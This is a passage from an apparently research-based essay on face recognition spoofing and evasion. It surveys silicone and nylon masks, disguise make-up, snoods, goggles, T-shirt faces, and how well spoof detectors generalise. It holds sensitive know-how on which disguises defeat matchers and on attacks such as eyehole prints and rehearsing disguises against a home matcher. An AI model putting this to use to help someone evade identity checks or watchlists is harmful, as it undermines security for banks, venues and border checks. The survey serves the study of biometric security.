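| Patches | Weight | Covered spoof | Masked customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes (3) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mask (4) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Elsewhere (3) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
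| Plain average | | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Weighted average | | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The weights widen the gap between the spoof and the customer from 0.18 to 0.56, which leaves much more room for a threshold.

In one experiment, the team added the weights to an existing detector, DeepPixBis, without retraining it. With a threshold set on bare faces only, false alarms on masked users fell from 64% to 41%, and the miss rate stayed below 2% for every kind of spoof. With a threshold set on both masked and bare faces, the complete method reduced the average of DeepPixBis's false alarm and miss rates only slightly, from 13.13% to 12.99%.

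The best version used a different network, MixFaceNet, and reduced that average to 8.51%, compared with 9.40% for Inception trained from scratch. It flagged 4.39% of masked users but missed 17.54% of covered replays. If we again assume independence, MixFaceNet and ArcFace together would accept 92.3% of masked customers, 15.8% of unmasked replays and 17.3% of covered ones. Inception trained from scratch would turn away more customers but let in far fewer thieves, so a bank might reasonably prefer it despite its worse average.

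An attacker could also exploit the method's weights, which are highest around the eyes. The team set them by hand and designed the labels only for protective masks. A thief could cut eyeholes in a print of the customer's face and show the camera his own eyes, putting real skin where the weights are highest. The matcher might reject him because his eyes are not the customer's, and a more accurate matcher would probably do better against this attack.

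### An experiment that would settle the question

The studies of matchers from 2017 to 2021 compare only a few systems, at different thresholds and on different people. Testing a detector separately also doesn't show how well a full system resists spoofing. Zakariyya lists full identity-proofing workflows among the things his study of detectors does not yet evaluate, in his 2026 slides for the Alan Turing Institute, *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing*.

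A better experiment would run many matchers on the same attacks. It should include older and newer matchers from the same developers, as NIST's tests of protective masks did. It should also include one network trained on progressively larger sets of photographs, so that little besides accuracy changes. Each matcher would run at a false match rate of one in 10,000, with separate thresholds for bare and masked faces. The attackers would use prints, replays, silicone masks, make-up and covered spoofs, all made from pictures other than the system's reference images.

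The researchers would then plot each matcher's attack match rate against its false non-match rate. If better recognition protects against spoofing, the matchers that reject the fewest customers will also accept the fewest spoofs of every kind. If the quality of the copy matters instead, greater accuracy will help against make-up and perhaps silicone, but the attack match rate for prints and replays will stay near 100% or rise as accuracy improves. Running a spoof detector on the same presentations and recording both decisions for each would show how often spoofs get past the whole system, without assuming that the two decisions are independent.

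Silicone masks would be the main expense. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had six, and Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019), in *Custom silicone Face Masks*, used eight to study commercial systems. If a matcher rejected all eight, and each mask counted as one independent trial, its true attack match rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. If it rejected all 50 masks in a larger set, the limit would fall to about 6%, just under the 7% ceiling that NIST recommends, but at $4,000 each those masks would cost $200,000.

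## Is deliberate disguise the same problem as a covered face?

A banned casino player only has to stop looking like his watchlist photograph, so he doesn't need a $4,000 silicone mask of somebody else. It seems roughly right to treat disguises that hide part of the face as larger coverings, which developers can train matchers to cope with as they did with protective masks. Optimists think this holds for anything he wears, but the evidence mostly points the other way for disguises that leave the face in view and change how it looks.

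### Removing information and adding false information

A protective mask removes the nose and mouth from the picture. It always sits in the same place, and software can easily learn to spot it. A false beard hides the jaw too, but it also gives the player a different jawline. Suppose that a share *q* of the squared length of his template comes from the part of his face that he covers. The cosine score of a new picture then depends on what the covering does:

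- If it only removes that part, the score is √(1 − *q*).
- If it replaces that part with an equal amount of unrelated information, the score is 1 − *q*.
- If it replaces that part with its exact opposite, the score is 1 − 2*q*.

With *q* = 0.4, the scores are 0.77, 0.60 and 0.20. A matcher with a threshold of 0.7 recognises the player behind a plain covering but not behind the false beard, although both hide the same area. Training the network to ignore beards would also make it ignore the real ones that help to identify honest visitors.

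As the sceptics point out, the player can also test disguises at home on a matcher he has downloaded. If each of 20 disguises independently has a 10% chance of defeating that matcher, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The casino's matcher may differ, so his chance of defeating it probably lies between 10% and 88%.

### Disguised faces from the web

*Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark of 11,157 images of 1,000 people, nearly all from the internet. Each person has an ordinary front-facing photograph, and 903 have a second one. Another 4,814 images show the same people with sunglasses, hats, veils, beards, make-up and the like, and 4,440 show other people who resemble them. Twelve teams entered matchers in a competition on these images. The competition tested only recognition, without a spoof detector.

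In the impersonation test, a matcher had to match two undisguised photographs of a person and reject the people who resembled him. In the evasion test, it had to match a person's disguised images with his ordinary photographs, or with each other, and reject strangers. A third test combined the two. The table gives the share of genuine pairs matched by the best entry and, for comparison, by VGG-Face, an older network.

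| Test | Best entry, 1% wrongly accepted | Best entry, 0.1% wrongly accepted | VGG-Face, 0.1% wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 96.8% | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Evasion | 90.7% | 80.6% | 15.7% |
| Combined | 90.6% | 79.3% | 17.7% |

Judged against NIST's limits, evasion was the harder problem in 2018, although Singh and colleagues conclude that impersonation degrades matchers more at strict settings. The two tests measure different errors. The evasion test counts the share of strangers wrongly accepted, which is an ordinary false match rate, while the impersonation test counts the share of lookalikes, which is closer to an attack match rate. NIST's recommended ceiling for attack match rates is 7%, and the best entry accepted only 1% of lookalikes while still matching 96.8% of the honest pairs. In the evasion test, the best entry missed about one pair in five even at a false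 match rate of 0.1%, which is ten times NIST's limit for logins.

Some of the difficulty did come from covering the face. For 3,298 of the 13,897 genuine pairs, at least two of the three best matchers missed the match at the 0.1% setting. Most of the pairs that all three missed had something over or near the eyes, while a new hairstyle above an uncovered face caused little trouble. This fits the idea of disguise as occlusion, but a protective mask covers the nose and mouth instead of the eyes. A matcher that learned during the pandemic to rely on the eyes might do worse on faces with sunglasses.

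The benchmark's main weakness is that nobody knows why the people in it look as they do. A "disguised" image may show someone hiding from photographers or someone who has grown a beard, and an "impersonator" may be a stranger with a similar face. Most of the people are celebrities, and none of them is known to have tested a disguise on a matcher. An image could enter the collection only if someone had correctly identified the person in it, so it probably lacks the most successful disguises.

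### People who chose their own disguises

In *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, Noyes and Jenkins (2019) asked 26 volunteers to disguise themselves, which removed the doubt about intent. For evasion, each volunteer received their own work photograph and tried to look unlike it. For impersonation, they tried to look like someone else of the same sex, once a person picked at random and once the person they most resembled. The volunteers chose their own methods, the researchers supplied make-up and props, and the best disguise in each condition won £50.

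This experiment is especially useful because the volunteers had to change how their faces looked without the usual coverings. They could not wear anything that a passport officer would tell them to take off, such as a hat, scarf or mask.

Thirty students who knew none of the volunteers then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They were right 95% of the time without disguises and 77% of the time with them. Evasion reduced their accuracy by 35 percentage points and impersonation by only 9. Impersonators did about as well with a random target as with one they already resembled. A second group, told about the disguises, showed a similar pattern. Noyes explains in the University of York's *Study reveals disguises are surprisingly effective* that evaders can change their appearance in any way, while impersonators can only change theirs to look like the target.

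Viewers who knew the volunteers saw through the impersonations, but evasion still reduced their accuracy. *New hairstyle or complexion effective in identity deception* (The Week, 2019) reported that people could reliably see through disguises when they knew the faces, which overstates their accuracy against evasion. A guard who has met the banned player many times should still do better than one who has only his photograph.

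These viewers were human. In *Seeing through disguise*, Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021) gave the task to a neural network trained to recognise faces. The disguises affected it much as they affect people who don't know the faces. This is direct evidence that evasion can impair a matcher without hiding much of the face, at least for one research network of that period.

Noyes and colleagues then tried to give the network something like familiarity. First they averaged its vectors from several pictures of each person. Suppose the casino's photograph of the player has the vector (1, 0) and his disguised face has the vector (0.28, 0.96). The score is 0.28, well below a threshold of 0.6. If the casino also has an old picture of him with a beard, at (0.6, 0.8), the average of the two pictures, rescaled to length 1, is (0.89, 0.45), and the disguised face scores 0.68 against it. But a lookalike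 at (0.5, 0.87), who scored 0.50 against the single photograph, now scores 0.84. In the experiment, too, averaging helped the network recognize people who had disguised themselves to avoid being identified, but made it harder to tell similar people apart.

The second method, which worked better, was to train a small classifier for each person to separate their pictures from everyone else's. The classifier learned both how the person's appearance varies and how they differ from people who look like them, which helped against evasion and impersonation. A casino could do the same if it had many pictures of a player with different hair, beards and glasses, but it often has only one.

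### Make-up by skilled artists

Everyday make-up and disguise make-up both go on the skin and leave the eyes uncovered. If disguise worked only by covering the face, the two should differ mainly in degree. *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues, 2021) compared them using pictures from online videos and posts. The set included 366 images of ordinary make-up, 88 of artists whose make-up hid their identity and 54 of artists imitating a particular person.

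The team ran two matchers, ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product, without a spoof detector. Each cell of the table lists the ArcFace figure first and the commercial product's second.

| False match rate | Ordinary make-up: wearer not recognised | Evasion: artist not recognised | Impersonation: artist accepted as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% / 0% | 41% / 71% | 90% / 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% / 1.1% | 67% / 77% | 69% / 69% |
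| 0.01% | 1.1% / 2.2% | 88% / 90% | 37% / 54% |
| 0.001% | 7.1% / 7.5% | 96% / 98% | 10% / 20% |

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, ordinary make-up defeated the matchers in 1 to 2% of attempts and disguise make-up in about 90%. Disguise make-up is much heavier, which explains part of the gap, but thick paint is not enough by itself. Drozdowski and colleagues show one artist whom both matchers still recognised after she had painted her whole face and changed her hair.

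Loosening the threshold makes impersonation easier and evasion harder, so impersonation succeeds more often than evasion at a loose threshold and less often at a strict one.

In the 2020 make-up study, a matcher set to one false match in 10,000 stopped about 98% of impersonations. Drozdowski and colleagues found that the same setting let through between 37% and 54%, a difference they attribute to the make-up artists' skill. Whether the artist resembled the target beforehand seemed to matter little, and some artists successfully imitated a person of the other sex. However, artists tend to post their successes, and the team kept only sharp, frontal pictures. The study did not test live attempts, such as at a bank's login camera, where the success rate might be lower.

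A spoof detector could look for the make-up itself. Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam (2026), in *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, tested detection but not recognition. They collected 853 pictures of people in realistic disguise make-up, including latex and silicone attachments, and 719 genuine pictures. Their detector examines seven regions of the face separately, such as the forehead, each eye and the nose. A first network processes the whole face, and the detector gives more weight to the regions that network relied on most.

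On people absent from its training data, the detector missed 6.84% of the disguises and raised false alarms on 11.10% of the genuine faces. An older detector missed 13.97% and raised false alarms on 13.82%. If the new rates carried over to a casino with 10,000 honest visitors a day, guards would have to stop about 1,100 of them. The rates may also understate the detector's errors. The disguises came from the web and Instagram, while some of the genuine pictures came from existing portrait collections, so the network could have learned to tell the sources apart.

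Taraghi and colleagues compared two networks as starting points for the detector. One commonly used for face recognition averaged 17.4% error, while a general image network averaged 10.4%. They suggest that a recognition network groups pictures by identity, and disguise make-up alters the cues it uses to do so. Two networks are too few to prove this, but the result does not support the hope that a network trained to recognise faces will also be good at detecting disguises.

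None of these studies tested the same faces in makeup on both a matcher and a spoof detector. If the published rates held and the errors were independent, about 0.0684 × 0.54 = 3.7% of skilled impersonations would get past both the new detector and the commercial matcher, with the matcher set to allow one false match in 10,000. As with silicone masks, impersonations that fool one system may be more likely to fool the other, so the true figure could be higher.

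### Disguises from a design studio

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2025) started by asking six product designers, rather than an algorithm, for ways to disguise a face. The designers came up with 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop, and the researchers tried rough models of 50 on themselves. Nineteen of these defeated every matcher and camera they used.

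All 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false features that left those areas visible failed, including a mask printed with another person's nose and mouth. The computed masks in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues had succeeded while covering much the same area as the masks that failed here. Most of the make-up also failed, but the researchers had painted their own faces and lacked the skill of the artists in the earlier study.

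The team then made seven disguises and asked 39 people to walk towards a camera at face height, as at an access gate. Three were snoods, tubes of thin printed fabric pulled up over the face. The others were safety goggles, glasses with small lights, a hat that floods the face with white light and a hat that projects moving colours onto it. The team tested recognition with open-source matchers and used no spoof detector.

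The table shows how many of the 22 white participants the software identified correctly. The first two columns of results show the figure from the setup that performed best on each disguise. The last two columns use a single matcher, QMagFace, which takes picture quality into account.

| Disguise | Best 2023 setup, list of 39 | Best 2024 setup, list of 39 | QMagFace, list of 39 | QMagFace, list of about 3,000 |
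|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with white light on | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

The first two columns of results are good evidence for the optimists. The newer matchers recognised most of the people wearing these snoods, even though their developers probably hadn't trained them on the snoods. Only the white light became more effective, by a difference of two people out of 22.

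But a casino has to choose one matcher before it knows which disguise a player will wear, and its list may contain thousands of faces. With about 3,000 faces on the list, QMagFace still identified 95% of the bare-faced participants, but its success with the striped snood fell from 62% to 20%. When a disguise leaves only a few usable features, someone else on a long list is more likely to match them better. A test with a small list can therefore greatly overstate how well a matcher would handle disguise with a police watchlist.

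The goggles worked as a disguise across all three ethnic groups. With the long list, QMagFace identified 24% of the white participants, 11% of the nine brown participants and 12% of the eight black participants who wore them. Safety goggles don't imitate another person's face and add little false information, but they hide the part of the face that matchers use when they can't see the mouth. Good results on protective masks therefore don't carry over to every simple covering.

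Petrelli and colleagues also added four more pictures of each participant to the list, taken from different angles. They expected this to help, but accuracy on bare faces dropped by about 20%. Their system stored the pictures separately, while the network in *Seeing through disguise* learned from a person's pictures together. More photographs of a banned player may help only if the software combines them well.

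The trial's 39 participants are too few for firm conclusions about ethnicity. Petrelli and colleagues write that the white light made black participants easier to recognise, but in their 2023 results the best setup identified 75% of them with the light on and 88% with it off, a difference of one person. All the participants were on the list, so the trial doesn't show how often an innocent visitor in a snood would trigger an alert.

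### A second face on a T-shirt

A shirt with a face printed on it leaves the wearer's own face unchanged but gives the system a second face to detect. The attack succeeds if the system uses the printed face for its comparison. The shirt is cheap, leaves the hands free, and can be hidden under a jacket until the attacker reaches the camera.

Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, recorded 1,608 attacks in which eight people wore 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. They first ran three programs that locate faces in a picture. The programs found the shirt's face more than 99% of the time, but they usually found the real face too, including in 97% of pictures where the wearer had a protective mask on. They found the real face much less often, about 8% of the time, only when wearers covered their faces with their hands.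 A guard at a staffed border gate would notice someone doing this, but an unattended gate might let them through.

Once the system has picked the face printed on the shirt, the matcher offers almost no protection. Ibsen and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which two matchers accepted about 99% of the shirts when the attacker knew which photograph the system held. As with a paper print, the printed face is uncovered, so a matcher's ability to handle covered faces doesn't help.

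In the 2023 tests, the best spoof detector missed about 12.5% of the shirts when set to flag the same share of genuine faces. Most of the detectors used only the cropped face. Ibsen and colleagues use the whole picture and measure how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the person's outline. A real face might begin 20 pixels below the top of the outline and a face on a shirt 300 pixels below it, so a threshold between those distances separates real faces from shirts.

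This detector made no errors on the 1,608 attacks and 152 genuine presentations, but the researchers chose the best threshold using the same data. It also relies on only one person being in view. That is reasonable at a border gate that admits travellers one at a time, but at a hotel entrance a child standing next to a tall parent would set it off, because the child's face is far below the parent's head. An attacker who lifts the shirt in front of his own face puts the printed face where a real one would be, so the operator would still need an ordinary spoof detector.

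### Hiding from public cameras

People who object to face recognition in public places consider some evasion legitimate. Petrelli and colleagues designed their disguises partly for civil rights activists. They point out that people in a street or shopping centre have no control over the video and may not know that software is comparing their faces with a list. Police have used the technology at demonstrations, and false matches have led to accusations against innocent people. In one British police trial in 2018, only 8 of 42 matches were correct. A disguise may be the only protection for someone who can't refuse to be filmed, and a better disguise detector would remove that protection.

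People in security and policing point out that a snood hides a fugitive as well as it hides a protester. In The Week, Jenkins warns against complacency about disguise in criminal and security settings. Police systems have become more accurate. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 British police study in which the system correctly identified 89% of test subjects on London streets, with an estimated false positive rate of 0.017% for a list of 10,000 people. That rate would still produce about 17 false alerts for every 100,000 passers-by, but British rules require an officer to check a match before anyone acts on it.

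The University of York names undercover officers and protected witnesses among the people who may need to evade face recognition, so the police have an interest in evasion too. A spoof detector can't infer intent, so lawmakers and whoever runs the camera must decide who may stay hidden.

### A test with the covered area held constant

To find out whether disguise is only heavier occlusion, researchers would need to vary the covering and the deception separately. They could film the same volunteers in five conditions:

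- with a bare face
- in a protective mask
- with plain patches over the same areas that their disguise will cover or alter
- in a disguise of their own choice
- in a disguise that they have improved over several rounds, using scores from a practice matcher

Older and newer matchers from the same developers would then compare each video with an ordinary photograph, at a false match rate of one in 10,000 and with several thousand other faces on the list. A spoof detector would classify the same videos.

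If a disguise works only by covering part of the face, the plain patches will cause about as many misses as the disguises, practice will help very little, and the matchers that do best on protective masks will also do best on disguises. If the false information in a disguise also matters, the disguises will cause more misses than the patches, and the gap will grow with practice. The make-up results suggest a wide gap, but for goggles it could be close to zero.

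The test would need more people than any of the experiments so far. With 39 volunteers, a measured miss rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which could hide a real difference between patches and disguises. With 200 volunteers, the margin would shrink to about 7 points.

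## Do spoof detectors recognise attacks they were not trained on?

The T-shirt detector made no errors partly because its developers knew that the false face would be on the wearer's chest. A bank's spoof detector also has to stop attacks that its developer has never seen. Detectors have become better at recognising ordinary prints and screens when the camera or room is new, but there is much less evidence that they recognise new kinds of attack instrument.

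### Learning the room instead of the spoof

Training rewards a detector for using any difference between genuine pictures and attacks, even one unrelated to spoofing. Suppose a developer films customers by a window in the morning and films prints of their faces under office lamps in the afternoon. The network can separate the two sets by the colour of the light, which is easier to detect than the texture of paper. It will do very well on the developer's remaining pictures, but it may flag an honest customer who logs in by lamplight and accept a print that a thief holds up near a window.

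A detector can learn the characteristics of a particular camera or screen in the same way. If every replay in the training data comes from one tablet, the network may learn that tablet's bluish tint and miss a replay shown on a phone with warmer colours.

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) trained the detector DeepPixBiS separately on each of four public datasets of prints and screen replays from 2012 to 2017: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. After training on Replay-Attack, whose makers used a fixed display, the detector made no errors on that dataset's test pictures. On the other three datasets, the average of its miss and false alarm rates was 47.4%, 50.9% and 61.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. At 61.3%, the detector accepted a larger share of attacks than of genuine faces.

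### When the threshold no longer fits

A detector can also fail on a new camera even if it still separates attacks from genuine faces as well as before. Suppose its scores run from 0 for genuine to 1 for an attack. On the developer's camera, genuine faces average 0.3 and prints average 0.7, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The developer sets the threshold at 0.5, two standard deviations from each average. The bank then installs the detector on two other cameras. One adds noise, which raises every score by 0.15, and the other smooths the picture, which lowers every score by the same amount.

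| Camera | Average genuine score | Average print score | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Noisy | 0.45 | 0.85 | 30.9% | 0.02% |
| Smoothing | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.02% | 30.9% |

Moving the threshold to 0.65 on the noisy camera and 0.35 on the smoothing one would bring all the error rates back to 2.3%. The bank can make this kind of correction without any examples of attacks, by collecting scores from honest customers on the new camera and setting the threshold to flag 1% of them. But it still won't know how many attacks the detector misses.

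Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment with cameras built into smart glasses. Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, collected 297,000 images of 50 people showing their own faces and 15 people wearing one of four silicone masks. The recordings show people sitting in cars and walking towards the camera, indoors and outdoors. The team set each threshold on separate validation images so that the detector would miss 1% of attacks, and kept it fixed for the test.

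| Training pictures | Test pictures | Attacks missed | Genuine faces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | In cars | 0.23% | 0% |
| Walking | Walking | 5.16% | 24.71% |
| In cars | Walking | 20.52% | 1.99% |
| Walking | In cars | 0.04% | 38.37% |

Changing the setting in one direction shifted the errors towards misses, and changing it in the other shifted them towards false alarms, as in the made-up example. A new threshold would probably not have fixed everything, because the detector also did badly when the team trained and tested it on people walking. The numbers are very uncertain because each is an average of three runs, with one imitation mask tested in each. The 95% confidence interval for the 38.37% extends from 0% to almost 100%.

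Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, test the effect of the threshold alone more cleanly. They asked general-purpose language models that accept pictures to rate each face between 0 and 1, without training them for the task, and varied only the dataset used to set the threshold. FaceLLM-8B averaged 32.2% error with a threshold from the same dataset as the test pictures and 42.4% with one from another dataset. InternVL3-8B's error rose only from 31.3% to 33.4%.

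### What the tests hold back

Researchers measure how well a detector generalises by testing it on something they left out of its training data. In a cross-dataset test, they may train on one dataset and test on another, or train on three of the four print-and-screen datasets and test on the fourth. The cameras, rooms and people are then new to the detector, but the attacks are still mostly prints and screens.

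A leave-one-attack-out test instead excludes one type of instrument from training. The SiW-M dataset of 2019 has 13 types of attack, so researchers can train a detector on 12, test it on the other, and repeat this for each type. Its successor, SiW-Mv2, has 14. This test comes closer to the bank's problem, but the pictures all come from one collection, so those used for training and testing may share cameras and rooms. The excluded attack may also resemble others in the training data. For example, a detector tested on silicone masks may have trained on paper masks, transparent masks and mannequins.

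Most of these studies report the half total error rate (HTER):

HTER = (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2

Lorenz and colleagues calculate the same average under the name ACER. An HTER of 10% can describe two detectors that a bank would regard very differently: one that misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of customers, and one that misses 19% of attacks and flags 1% of customers.

Averaging over instruments hides even more. In *DINOFAS*, Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the leave-one-attack-out test on SiW-Mv2 and compared their new detector with earlier ones, including MD-FAS from 2022 and one built on the pre-trained image network DINO. Their table gives the HTER for seven of the 14 held-out instruments and the average over all of them.

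| Instrument absent from training | MD-FAS | DINO | DINOFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty glasses | 29.50% | 8.52% | 19.62% |
| Make-up that hides identity | 1.30% | 18.16% | 7.47% |
| Make-up that imitates someone | 24.50% | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| Cosmetic make-up | 10.90% | 18.88% | 6.32% |
| Silicone imitation mask | 9.20% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| Screen replay | 17.90% | 7.05% | 5.93% |
| Print | 9.60% | 13.99% | 9.88% |
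| Average of all 14 | 9.40% | 5.09% | 4.31% |

DINOFAS has the best average, but an attacker would choose the attack it detects worst, which is novelty glasses. If the false alarm rate in that test was 1%, the detector missed about 38% of those attacks. It was also unreliable on prints, which are simple and among the cheapest attacks, even though it had trained on 13 other types, including screen replays.

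### Aligning the datasets

One remedy tries to remove whatever reveals which dataset a picture came from. The developer adds a second network that looks at the detector's internal description of a picture and guesses its source. The first network learns to recognise spoofs while making that guess as hard as possible. If *L*(spoof) is the error in recognising spoofs and *L*(source) is the error in guessing the dataset, the first network minimises

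*L*(spoof) − *λ* · *L*(source)

where *λ* controls how much importance the developer gives to hiding the source. If the second network can do no better than chance, the detector has little left from which to learn a particular room or camera.

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two uses of this idea. Domain adaptation aligns the training data with pictures from the place where the detector will work, which the bank must first collect. Domain generalisation aligns several training datasets with one another, in the hope that the detector will also work in places nobody has filmed.

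Alignment can remove information the detector needs. If one dataset contains all the silicone imitation masks, a network trained to hide which dataset a picture came from also has to hide some of what distinguishes silicone. SSDG, a method from 2020, reduces this problem by aligning only the genuine faces and letting the attacks differ. In the smart-glasses study, Ramachandra and colleagues instead sorted the pictures into nine groups by properties such as brightness and blur, and trained the detector to hide which group a picture belonged to. Without this step, false alarms rose from 38.37% to 57.89% when they trained the detector on people walking and tested it on people in cars.

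DINOFAS mixes the datasets by rescaling some of a picture's internal features so that their average and spread move towards those of another picture, roughly as if a different camera had taken it. It does this only between two genuine faces or two attacks. When Ibrahim and colleagues allowed any two pictures to be paired, the average HTER on held-out datasets rose from 9.09% to 13.36%, probably because the rescaling also transferred signs of spoofing.

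In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, most of the improvement since 2019 came in the first year. When trained on three of the print-and-screen datasets and tested on the fourth, the alignment method MADDG from 2019 had an average HTER of 23.07%. SSDG reduced this to 11.29% in 2020, and DINOFAS to 9.09% in 2026. On Replay-Attack, DINOFAS did worse than SSDG, at 17.25% against 11.71%.

### Modelling genuine faces

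Another remedy would be a detector that learns what genuine faces look like and flags anything else. Honest customers all show real faces, so the developer wouldn't have to collect every kind of spoof attackers might invent.

DINOFAS uses a version of this idea. It learns one vector *c*, the prototype, that stands for a genuine face. It then measures how far the vector *z* of a new picture is from *c*, after scaling both to length 1. If *s* is their cosine score, the distance is

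*d* = √(2 − 2*s*)

Training pulls genuine faces to within about 0.5 of the prototype and pushes spoofs beyond about 1.6. A genuine face with *s* = 0.9 is at a distance of 0.45, which is close enough. A spoof with *s* = 0.2 is at 1.26, so training pushes it further away. At login, the bank would flag any face whose distance exceeds the threshold.

However, DINOFAS also trains on spoofs, so it can still learn what those particular spoofs look like. A detector trained only on genuine faces avoids this, but it can mistake an unfamiliar camera, a medical mask or a deep shadow for an attack, because these also differ from its training data. In the earlier study of protective masks, detectors trained on both genuine faces and attacks from OULU-NPU still flagged many bare-faced users in a new dataset. A detector trained without attacks has even less information for distinguishing them from harmless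 differences.

The best DINOFAS result depended on more than the distance. The detector had an average HTER of 14.16% on held-out datasets when it was trained only to separate genuine faces from spoofs by their distance from the prototype. The full design also has a branch that classifies the type of attack, a rule that keeps this branch from changing the shared network, and a penalty that makes the two branches learn different things. No partial version got below 13.30%, while the complete one reached 9.09%. A larger version of the same network did worse, at 11.44%. If Ibrahim and colleagues used these comparisons to choose their final design, the test datasets were not entirely unseen and 9.09% is somewhat optimistic.

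### Manufacturing spoofs

A developer who lacks real attacks can make artificial ones. Software can draw moiré stripes over a genuine face, shift its colours as a printer would or add the glare of a screen. The developer then adds the altered pictures to the training data, labelled as attacks. Because these effects can be applied to pictures from any camera and room, the detector can't use the camera or room to tell which pictures are spoofs. According to Lorenz and colleagues, earlier research found that retraining large image networks with artificial spoof effects substantially reduced their errors on new datasets.

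Other developers train on computer-generated faces, which also avoids the privacy problems of collecting real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues trained DINOFAS only on SynthASpoof, a dataset of such faces, and tested it on the four datasets of real people. Its HTER ranged from 9.12% on Replay-Attack to 31.30% on CASIA-FASD and averaged 21.41%. This was the lowest average of the methods they compared, but more than twice the 9.09% that DINOFAS reached after training on three real datasets. Developers who generate training images also have to know which attacks to depict, just as those who draw beards and scarves on faces to train a matcher have to know which disguises to draw.

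### Borrowing a large pre-trained model

The public spoof datasets contain a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of training pictures. Companies train general image networks on millions or billions, so such a network may already represent the texture of paper or the glow of a screen. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 24 pre-trained networks. They left each network unchanged and trained only one layer on top of it, which computes

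*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the network's vector for a picture, *w* and *b* are the weights the researchers train, and *σ* converts the result into a probability that the face is genuine. If this simple layer can separate spoofs from genuine faces, the vector must already contain the information that distinguishes them.

The features of InternViT-6B, the largest image network in the InternVL family, clearly contained the information needed to detect spoofs. With only about 3,200 trained weights, the network averaged 1.6% error when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, the average rose to 32.0%. The much smaller CLIP ViT-B/32, which had learned to match pictures with captions, averaged 12.6% within datasets but did slightly better across them, at 31.6%. DeepPixBiS averaged 43.1% across datasets. Pre-training therefore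 helped, but a detector that gets nearly a third of its decisions wrong is useless to a bank.

The next step is to adapt the pre-trained network itself. Retraining all of it on a small dataset could destroy what it has learned, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps each original table of weights *W* and adds a correction that is the product of two thin tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

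If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 768 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 768 columns. The developer then trains only 12,288 weights, about 2% as many.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues adapted 30 image networks this way. The best two, CLIP ViT-B/16 and the image network from the language model LLaVA-NeXT-7B, averaged 0.4% error within a dataset and 19.8% across datasets. The latter was modestly better than the 22.9% averaged by FLIP-MCL, an earlier spoof detector built on CLIP. Adapting InternViT-6B reduced its error within datasets from 1.6% to 0.7% but raised its error across datasets from 32.0% to 39.8%, which suggests that the extra training mainly fitted it more closely to the training cameras and rooms.

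The team also tested whole language models, which can explain their decisions in words. Without training for the task, the best of 16 models averaged 31.1% error, and several were close to 50%. InternVL3-8B had 9.2% error on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack. The researchers then trained it on 55,534 questions and answers about pictures from OULU-NPU, mixed with general descriptions of faces. After this training, it averaged 17.0% error on the three datasets not used in the training, with a separate threshold for each. All 16 models were open and had 2 to 13 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better.

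Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues acknowledge that their test held out datasets but not types of attack. The same is true of the benchmark by Lorenz and colleagues. Both studies measure how well a detector trained on prints and replays works with new cameras and in new rooms. They provide no evidence about how well it detects other types of attack.

### Nylon imitation masks from Etsy

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested a cheap kind of mask that spoof detectors had probably not been trained on. The team ordered 28 of them from a seller on Etsy, an online marketplace. Each is a stretchable nylon hood printed with a photograph of the target's face. Making one requires no 3D scan or sculptor, because the fabric takes the shape of the wearer's face.

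The team used an iPhone 11 Pro to film 100 people showing their own faces and 25 people wearing the hoods. Some hoods had the printed face at the front and others had it at the back of the head. The team also put hoods on mannequins, for a total of 51,218 attack images. They then ran five existing detectors without retraining them. Each detector came in four versions, trained on different combinations of three public datasets.

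The table gives averages over the four versions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector's miss rate and false alarm rate are the same. In the last column, the threshold is set to let 5% of attacks through.

| Detector | Equal error rate, worn on the face | Equal error rate, back of the head | Equal error rate, mannequin's face | False alarms at 5% misses, worn on the face |
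|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% | 1.94% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% | 3.41% |
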